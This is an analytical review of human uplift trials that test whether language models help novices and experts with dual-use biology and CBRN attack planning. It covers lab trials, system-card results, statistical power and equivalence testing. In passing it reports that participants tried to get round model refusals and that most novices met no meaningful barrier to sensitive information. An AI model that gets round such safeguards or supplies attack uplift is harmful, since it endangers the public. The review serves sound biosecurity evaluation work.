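*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to writing code for simulated equipment. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest problem. With AI, they could consult several leading models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, they could search the web, but had to use a setting that leaves out AI answers.

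After adjustment, novices' share of correct answers rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The researchers report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time may explain why some novices beat the experts, but not the gap between novices with and without AI, who had the same limit.

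AI made no clear difference on the longest problem, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone working on it the key scientific paper, so those without AI didn't have to find it. On most of the other tasks, much of AI's help probably came from finding the right information.

The study's main weakness is its samples. It had 57 participants, but ten of them answered all the questions in six of the eight sets. These ten had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Alternating prevents differences in ability between people from distorting the comparison, but ten people are too few to represent novices well, however many questions each of them answers. Most of the ten were also staff working on site, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language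 models or writing prompts. The participants were novices in biology but may have been more skilled with AI than most people.

The other 47 participants could program, and each typically did a single coding task, either with AI or without.

On many tests, the models alone scored higher than novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result is weak evidence that people added anything, because the study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant for each, and the researchers stopped early after a few participants found questions posted in full online.

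### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial was much larger and more carefully controlled. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to an AI arm and 76 to a control arm. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

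The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which represents the main stages of making a virus from its genetic code. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions.

The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew which participants had AI. They also changed some rules along the way. After the trial, for example, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of one material. They did not yet know which arm would benefit, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to suit the result they wanted.

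Participants knew whether they had AI, but they worked under pseudonyms. Among staff, only the two who collected the samples knew which arm each person was in. Samples from both arms were mixed together before anyone assessed them. Most outcomes were instrument readings, such as cell counts, which leave little room for generous marking.

To keep AI out of the control arm, the researchers blocked chatbots, AI search answers, email and messaging on both the laptops and the network, and put the two arms in separate rooms. Four of the 76 control participants later admitted to occasional AI use. Even if those four had used it fully, and allowing for two people in the AI arm who left without using it, the measured effect would be about 92% of the true one under the contamination formula (75/77 − 4/76). Contamination can't explain the result unless many more control participants used AI without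 admitting it.

All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers assigned them to an arm, so the arms began with the same training, although a real novice may have had none. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so those filters can't explain the result. GPT-5 became available to the AI arm six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the estimate covers a changing set of models.

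| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

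These figures include the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, each counted in the arm they were assigned to. None of the differences is statistically significant. The closest is for keeping cells alive (p = 0.059), but the researchers tested only whether AI helped, not whether it harmed. The more usual two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this task with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who gave up, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

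### What can nine successes show?

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which is far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They based their sample size on pilot work, which suggested much higher success rates:

| Task | Control arm: planned | Control arm: actual | AI arm: planned | AI arm: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
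| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

When planning the study, the researchers estimated AI's benefit about right for keeping cells alive but far too high for the other two tasks. They were furthest off on joining DNA, where they expected AI to add 27 percentage points but the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

Low success rates greatly reduce a trial's power. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

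$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, slightly more than a doubling, the formula gives 72 people per arm, close to the 75 the researchers aimed for. To detect a doubling of the actual control rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 350 people per arm.

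Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had helped that much, a trial like this one would still have found no significant difference almost two times in three. The chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, was 73%.

The confidence interval for AI's effect on completing the core sequence runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the gain of 21.6 points used to plan the trial. Expressed as a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio of 2.1. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that AI doubled or halved the small share who did.

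Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control arm's.

Most people who predicted the results also expected both arms to do better than they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

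| Median prediction for the core sequence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was at first. But the groups are small, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

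Whether the trial contradicts the predictions depends on the measure. Its results rule out the 15-point gain that the median forecaster expected, but are consistent with the expected ratio of 2.25. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Lowering it is reasonable for someone who had expected AI to get a quarter of novices through the sequence, but would be a mistake for anyone who read the result as showing that AI had no effect.

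### How hard should the task be?

Choosing a task had already been a problem in a smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the web succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the web. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

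Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anyone in the control arm can complete, because AI can't raise a success rate that is already near 100%. But the larger trial shows that a task can also be too hard. With about 76 people in each arm, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success is roughly 70% if half of the control arm succeeds. That chance falls to about 36% if 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, and to roughly 30% if 90% succeeds. Very hard tasks are a good choice only if researchers expect AI to help many people complete them.

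They also argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and concentrate on describing in detail how people use AI, because participants and settings vary too much. This goes too far, because variation between people is the reason for large samples, and a close description of five people may reveal little about anyone else. Still, detailed records can show things that success rates can't. In an early version of the pilot, for example, a model with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

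Their most useful suggestion is to split a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. The eight-week trial did this only in part, because participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce a virus. More people in the AI arm passed the first task, so more of them got to try the second. Among those who passed, 26% in the AI arm (14 of 53) and 21% in the control arm (9 of 42) produced a virus. The ratio is about 1.2, compared with 1.54 among all participants, but this comparison is no longer randomized because it includes only people who passed the first task.

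### Progress short of success

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by measuring how far everyone got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step in joining DNA. They estimate a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

This is better evidence of a benefit than the core sequence provides, but it is weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds. People had to complete each step to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through the later steps. The first step of each task was only to report having started. AI may have helped people start sooner, which is a benefit but a small part of succeeding.

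Intermediate measures can also fail to track progress towards the goal. The researchers preregistered a "milestone" for each task that was meant to be easier than full success. But in the virus production task, 14 people in the AI arm achieved full success and only ten reached the milestone.

Timing is clearer evidence that AI helped with one task, keeping cells alive. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. A shorter trial might therefore have found a larger difference in success on this task.

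The researchers also combined the five tasks in a single statistical model, which assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related but not identical, and that some participants are better than others at all the tasks. The model shifts uncertain estimates towards the overall pattern, so the ratio for the core sequence rises from 0.79 to 1.32. For a typical new task of the same kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

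This is a sensible best guess, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to tasks like these five. If 78% of people succeed at a task without AI, help can multiply the success rate by at most about 1.3, but the ratio can be much larger for a task that almost nobody completes unaided.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI arm's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks. Both also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That comparison puts AI at a slight disadvantage, because participants could split their votes among several models. Still, it makes sense that a video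 would teach a manual technique better than text.

Participants who used AI more weren't clearly more successful at keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between using AI and succeeding, but the evidence is weak because the estimate is imprecise and struggling participants may have used AI more.

### A planning mistake counted as a manual one

The result for joining DNA seemed to show that novices could plan the work with AI but failed because they lacked the manual skill to do it. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a method for joining them, then do the work by hand. In the original data, 56 people in the AI arm requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded.

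*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, shows that this was largely due to how the trial recorded people's choices. The original rule counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the participant had also asked for wrong ones, so someone who didn't know which pieces to use could pass by requesting several. The new analysis, which drew on participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

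| AI arm | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Failed because of the choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after a workable choice | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Of the 31 people who made unworkable choices, 27 used the wrong pieces and the other four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Under the original coding, 92% of the failures came after the planning stage, compared with only 35% in the reanalysis.

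Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this in the chats, but the coding rule hid how many people the bad advice could have affected. People can choose the pieces at a computer, so a lack of manual skill can't explain why so many chose the wrong ones.

The new figures may overstate the role of planning, though. The 41% is an upper estimate of how novices in general would do with a correct plan, because people who chose well may also have been better at the manual work. Some of the others would probably have failed even with the right pieces. Using only the last attempt could also overstate planning failures, because a participant who began with the right pieces, made a manual mistake and then switched to the wrong ones would count as one.

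The counts also cover only the AI arm, so they help explain why people with AI failed, but not why people without AI did about as well. Explaining that would require recoding the control arm's notebooks in the same way.

Newer models seem to have fixed much of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models recommend the right pieces and method, no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written questions better. This is evidence of better advice but not of greater uplift, because a novice still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out.

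### Why the two studies disagree

Chance may account for some of the difference between the written and laboratory results. As a ratio of success rates rather than odds, the effect on the written tasks has an interval from about 2.4 to about 5.3. The interval for the core laboratory sequence extends up to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly. The true effects probably differ, but perhaps by less than the headline estimates do.

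The written tasks were also easier to complete with AI, because participants could submit the model's answer as their own. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still had to turn it into a series of actions, and one bad step could ruin the result.

A test question also contains the information needed to answer it, and an expert has usually written it. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask and what to tell the model. The members of the public who left out important symptoms when consulting a chatbot had the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This could explain why models that did well on biology tests still led so many people to the wrong pieces of DNA.

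People without AI also had more opportunity to catch up in the laboratory. On the written tasks, they mostly had 90 minutes and no feedback on their answers, and their scores barely improved as they worked. People in the laboratory's control arm had up to 156 hours, instructional videos and unlimited attempts, and they could see when their cells had died. More than half of them learned to keep cells alive.

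Laboratory participants may also have used AI less effectively than the staff who did the written tasks. A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors suggests that the trial may therefore understate what the same models could do for people with more practice. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at keeping cells alive.

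Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The reanalysis makes bad advice look more important, and manual skill less important, than the original results suggested. That should affect expectations for newer models, because developers can improve a model's advice more easily than a user's manual skill.

When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat of the trial with updated models, the median prediction for the AI arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis came out. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then joined the DNA correctly, about 25 people would have completed that task instead of 12. If a third of those had completed the other two core tasks, as 4 of the original 12 did, about 8 of the 77 would have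 finished the whole sequence, or 11%, which matches the forecast for 2030. This calculation is optimistic about the manual work, but it assumes no improvement in AI's help with the other two tasks.

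## Can volunteers show what a malicious user could do?

The novices in the eight-week laboratory trial worked with harmless materials, and presumably none of them wanted to hurt anyone. AI companies and governments use such trials to judge what malicious users could do. To do so, they must generalize from volunteers to attackers, whom no study can recruit. They must also generalize from the average participant to the most capable few, since a single success could be catastrophic. Reweighting the sample can't solve the first problem, because it works only if the sample includes some attackers.

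### How volunteers differ from attackers

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports one of the largest studies of this kind, which Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The 527 participants wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. In most subjects, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree.

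Amazon's study excluded more skilled people, so it can't show how much the model would help a trained biologist. The researchers argue that including them would inflate the measured effect, because they can already plan an attack without AI. But random assignment would put skilled people in both arms, so their existing ability would cancel out. The researchers' better reason is that most safety policies focus on whether AI creates new attackers.

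Each volunteer got a page about an invented attacker's life and motives to help them think like that person. The page is a weak substitute for a real motive. A committed attacker may continue for months after failures that would make a volunteer lose interest, but may also be too afraid of arrest to order supplies or ask anyone for help.

The volunteers had six hours to write a plan, and one group had four more to revise it with the model. The researchers told graders not to penalise sketchy plans, since a real attacker might have weeks or months to fill in the details. More time could also help people without AI, as it did in the laboratory trial, so a longer study might find more successes in both arms but less uplift. An attacker who uses an AI for a long time also risks detection. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI found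 that misuse would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives a provider time to notice.

Most of Amazon's scenarios had a lone attacker, and all of them set a budget. A richer group could divide the work among a biologist, someone good with AI and someone who knows how to avoid attention, or could pay for skills its members lack.

The researchers also chose the weapon and the target, whereas an attacker can look for whichever route AI makes easiest. Suppose there are ten possible routes and AI makes a large difference to only one. A study that picks a route at random has a 90% chance of finding little uplift, while an attacker who explores several may find the one where AI helps most. However, a fixed assignment spares volunteers a choice that a novice could easily get wrong.

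Finally, a study can test a model with its safeguards on or off. Turning them off lets the study estimate what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. A study that leaves them on estimates the danger from the product as sold, but only if volunteers try as hard as an attacker would to get past refusals. This may take little effort. In the study of written biology tasks, nearly 90% of novices reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information, according to Scale AI, a company involved in the study. However, their tasks were test questions, and openly malicious requests may be refused more often. Removing safeguards also isn't always fully effective. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without them still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks.

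### Two early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial of language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. Four teams, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to plan an attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Eight experts in biology or security then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

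| | Teams | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | 2.99 | 4.32 |
| Internet and a language model | 8 | 3.30 | 1.98 | 5.11 |

In the study by Mouton and colleagues, teams without AI scored 0.22 points higher than teams with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not assist with planning a biological attack, but twelve teams are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The 95% confidence interval from the published scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points with AI to a gain of about 0.8. One model also refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to search engines, so the result partly reflects that model's safeguards.

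Three extra teams, all with AI, show how much scores depended on who was in a team. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third was highly experienced with language models but not with biology or operations, and it scored highest, at 5.24. The chat logs suggest that it owed its score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, more than to its skill with language models. The graders also didn't formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

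OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They worked alone on five research tasks for up to five hours. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain may come from their knowledge, the lack of refusals or chance.

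OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had tested each task and measure separately, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, the threshold for each would be 0.5%. The correction reduces the chance that one of many tests will appear significant by luck. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

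The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test and no correction for multiple comparisons. He is right that a single test of total accuracy would have suited the question better. Ideally, OpenAI would have committed to that test in advance, because choosing a test after seeing the results also raises the chance of a false positive.

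Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that was slightly more able by chance would tend to lead on every one. He also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five people would still be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

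Walsh (2024) makes the more basic objection that both trials tested access to information rather than the ability to create a threat. OpenAI accepts this limit and also warns that standard significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, although missing a real danger could be far more harmful.

OpenAI kept the sample small partly for safety, because every participant learns something about dangerous biology. Other trials have been even smaller. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked biologists to assess a threat that was not yet public. The ten with a language model scored 28 on average and the two with only web search averaged 43, but two people are too few for a useful comparison.

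### Trials in system cards

Developers now report many of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial produced the 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 mentioned earlier. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

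In 2026, Anthropic ran trials with more highly trained people. According to its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already published. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
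|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working by itself | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet. Its result fell well short of the average below 1.8 that Anthropic had said would be notable. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that averages of ten people can be unreliable. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

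On average, the group using Mythos Preview did about a third better than the group using Opus 4.6, but the best protocol from each group had two critical failures. Both the average and the best protocol matter when assessing what the most capable users could do. The model also did about as well without a biologist as with one, so the human participants seem to have added little on this task.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. This defensive task avoided asking people to plan an attack. The graders could not reliably distinguish the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. However, every team had the model, so the evidence of uplift is mostly opinion. Seven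 of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 could help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one rated it 0. With so few raters, choosing different experts could have changed the conclusion.

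These judgements affect which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic says it can't be fully sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, so it applies safeguards as if it could. In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about Mythos 5, saying that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In cybersecurity, a model can often attempt the whole task itself in a test environment. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card compares models on developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Such scores are useful evidence of what a skilled attacker who can direct the model could do, but weaker evidence about a beginner, who may not know what to ask for. Measuring how much a model helps beginners would require a human trial. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning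 a cybersecurity study.

### How an average can hide a dangerous few

AI can lower the average score and still increase the number of people who could do serious harm. Suppose that experts score plans from 0 to 10 and that only a plan above 8.5 would work. Without AI, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With AI, some users improve a great deal and others follow bad advice, so the mean falls to 3.9 but the standard deviation rises to 2. The share of plans above a cut-off $c$ is

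$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Without AI, the cut-off is 3 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.13% of plans would work. With AI it is only 2.3 standard deviations above, and about 1.1% would work. Workable plans are now about eight times as common, although the average plan is slightly worse.

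A study with 30 people in each arm would have a 72% chance of finding no workable plan in the AI arm, and the averages would make the AI look slightly unhelpful.

RAND's scores have a similar pattern, since the teams with AI wrote both the best and the worst of the 12 main plans. But twice as many teams had AI as did not, so this would happen by chance about four times in ten. OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. This method is better suited to finding the few people who could be dangerous, but it needs many more than 25 people in each group.

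### What can zero successes rule out?

Anthropic looked for exceptional individuals in another trial of Mythos Preview. Ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. According to Anthropic, even one plan would have been notable if graders thought it could work and that the model had helped substantially, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard.

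The criterion is sensible, but ten people are too few for the result to be very reassuring. If each person has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the probability that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that the data can't exclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if none of 30 volunteers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. For ten volunteers, the rule gives 30%, and the exact answer is 26%. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 volunteers, with none succeeding.

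These limits apply only to people like the volunteers, doing the same task in the same amount of time. They are also limits on the success rate with AI, not on the uplift. If a study has 30 people per arm and nobody in either arm succeeds, AI might have made no difference, or it might have raised the true success rate from 0.1% to 5%.

### Asking whether a dangerous effect can be excluded

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that AI has no effect and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Small studies therefore tend to find no significant uplift, even when AI does help. In equivalence testing, researchers instead decide in advance how large an effect would be dangerous, assume that the true effect is at least that large, and reject that assumption only if the data rule out an effect that large.

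A full equivalence test rules out large effects in both directions, but a misuse study only needs to rule out large increases. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a one-sided version to test whether AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%.

Suppose that researchers decide that an increase of 10 percentage points in the success rate would be dangerous. Two invented studies find the same success rates, 10% without AI and 14% with it:

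| People in each arm | Increase (90% confidence interval) | Significant uplift? | Dangerous increase excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 points (−7 to 15) | No | No |
| 500 | 4 points (0.6 to 7.4) | Yes | Yes |

Only the larger study gives any grounds for reassurance, though a careless reader would find the smaller one reassuring and the larger one alarming. The answer also depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or relative terms, since the eight-week laboratory trial could exclude a 10-point increase but not a doubling.

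Amazon's researchers did set a threshold in advance, an increase of 10% of the scale, but they put the burden of proof on showing that an increase is material. An increase counts as material only if it is at least that large, remains statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an old one. Each condition makes false alarms less likely but also makes it easier to miss a real danger.

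Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. For the other three kinds of weapon, material uplift was neither proven nor ruled out.

The comparison for revised plans has a separate flaw that would exaggerate uplift. People revised their plans with the model on a second day, and the researchers compared the revisions with their first attempts. Nobody had a second day without the model, so any improvement includes the benefit of four more hours' work.

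Equivalence testing can't determine how much uplift would be dangerous. OpenAI called for more research on this question because it didn't know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. If success is very rare without AI, even an increase of one percentage point could be far too much, and a study would need thousands of participants to rule it out.

### Do these studies understate or overstate the danger?

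Studies with volunteers may understate what a malicious user could do. Many participants are novices with little practice at using AI, most studies test only one route to causing harm, and models improve while researchers are still writing up their results. Anthropic reports that Claude's score on a virology troubleshooting test rose from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

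The biosecurity organisation SecureBio adds that inexperience in the laboratory may be weaker protection than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks by themselves, but they think learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The laboratory trial's results are consistent with both views, since more than half of the control arm learned to keep cells alive but few people in either arm completed the core sequence.

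Studies may also overstate what a malicious user could do, because they remove obstacles that an attacker would face. Laboratory volunteers are given equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they don't risk prison. In planning studies, experts judge whether a plan would work, but nobody tests it. OpenAI was surprised by how easy it already was to find dangerous information online. Since attacks remain rare, it suspects that the main obstacle is access to laboratories and expertise. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon.

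That record is less reassuring if attackers chose other methods because they lacked the knowledge, since AI could remove the obstacle that kept such attacks rare. If few people want to use such weapons, or they can't get the materials, better advice will change much less. The uplift studies can't show which explanation is right, because they assign everyone the task and often supply the materials.

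Making the other steps easy affects the difference between the arms more than the ratio. Suppose that AI raises success at the laboratory work from 5% to 10%, and that an attacker has a 20% chance of managing everything else:

$$0.05\times 0.2 = 1\% \qquad\qquad 0.10\times 0.2 = 2\%$$

In the laboratory study, AI would raise the success rate from 5% to 10%, while the real rate would rise from 1% to 2%. Both rates double, but the study finds a gain of 5 percentage points when the real gain is 1. If AI also raised the chance of managing everything else from 20% to 30%, the real rate would rise from 1% to 3%. The study would then overstate the gain in percentage points but understate the ratio, because it would show success doubling when it actually triples.

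No one can say which reading is right overall. The clearest bias comes from the age of the models, because it mostly works in one direction. Results from 2023 or 2025 probably understate what the same people could do with a 2026 model, unless its safeguards are much more effective.

### What outsiders cannot check

Readers of a system card usually have to trust the developer's account of its own trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to make these accounts easier to judge. Its first version covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but most of its requirements suit both.

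Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, and which results would count for or against a dangerous capability. They should give an example question and answer, describe the graders and how often they agreed, and report averages, best results and uncertainty. For human comparison groups, they should describe how they recruited participants and got them to do their best. They should also report whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

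A study must also specify the exact model version and which safeguards were active. Human trials are slow, so the model tested may differ from the one released. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version without safeguards and used automated tests to argue that the released model had comparable capabilities.

Some details would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld its full list of tasks and its grading rubric, and participants had to sign confidentiality agreements. So an outsider can't check whether the tasks covered the hard parts of the process, or whether a plan that lost marks for a missing step would really have failed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

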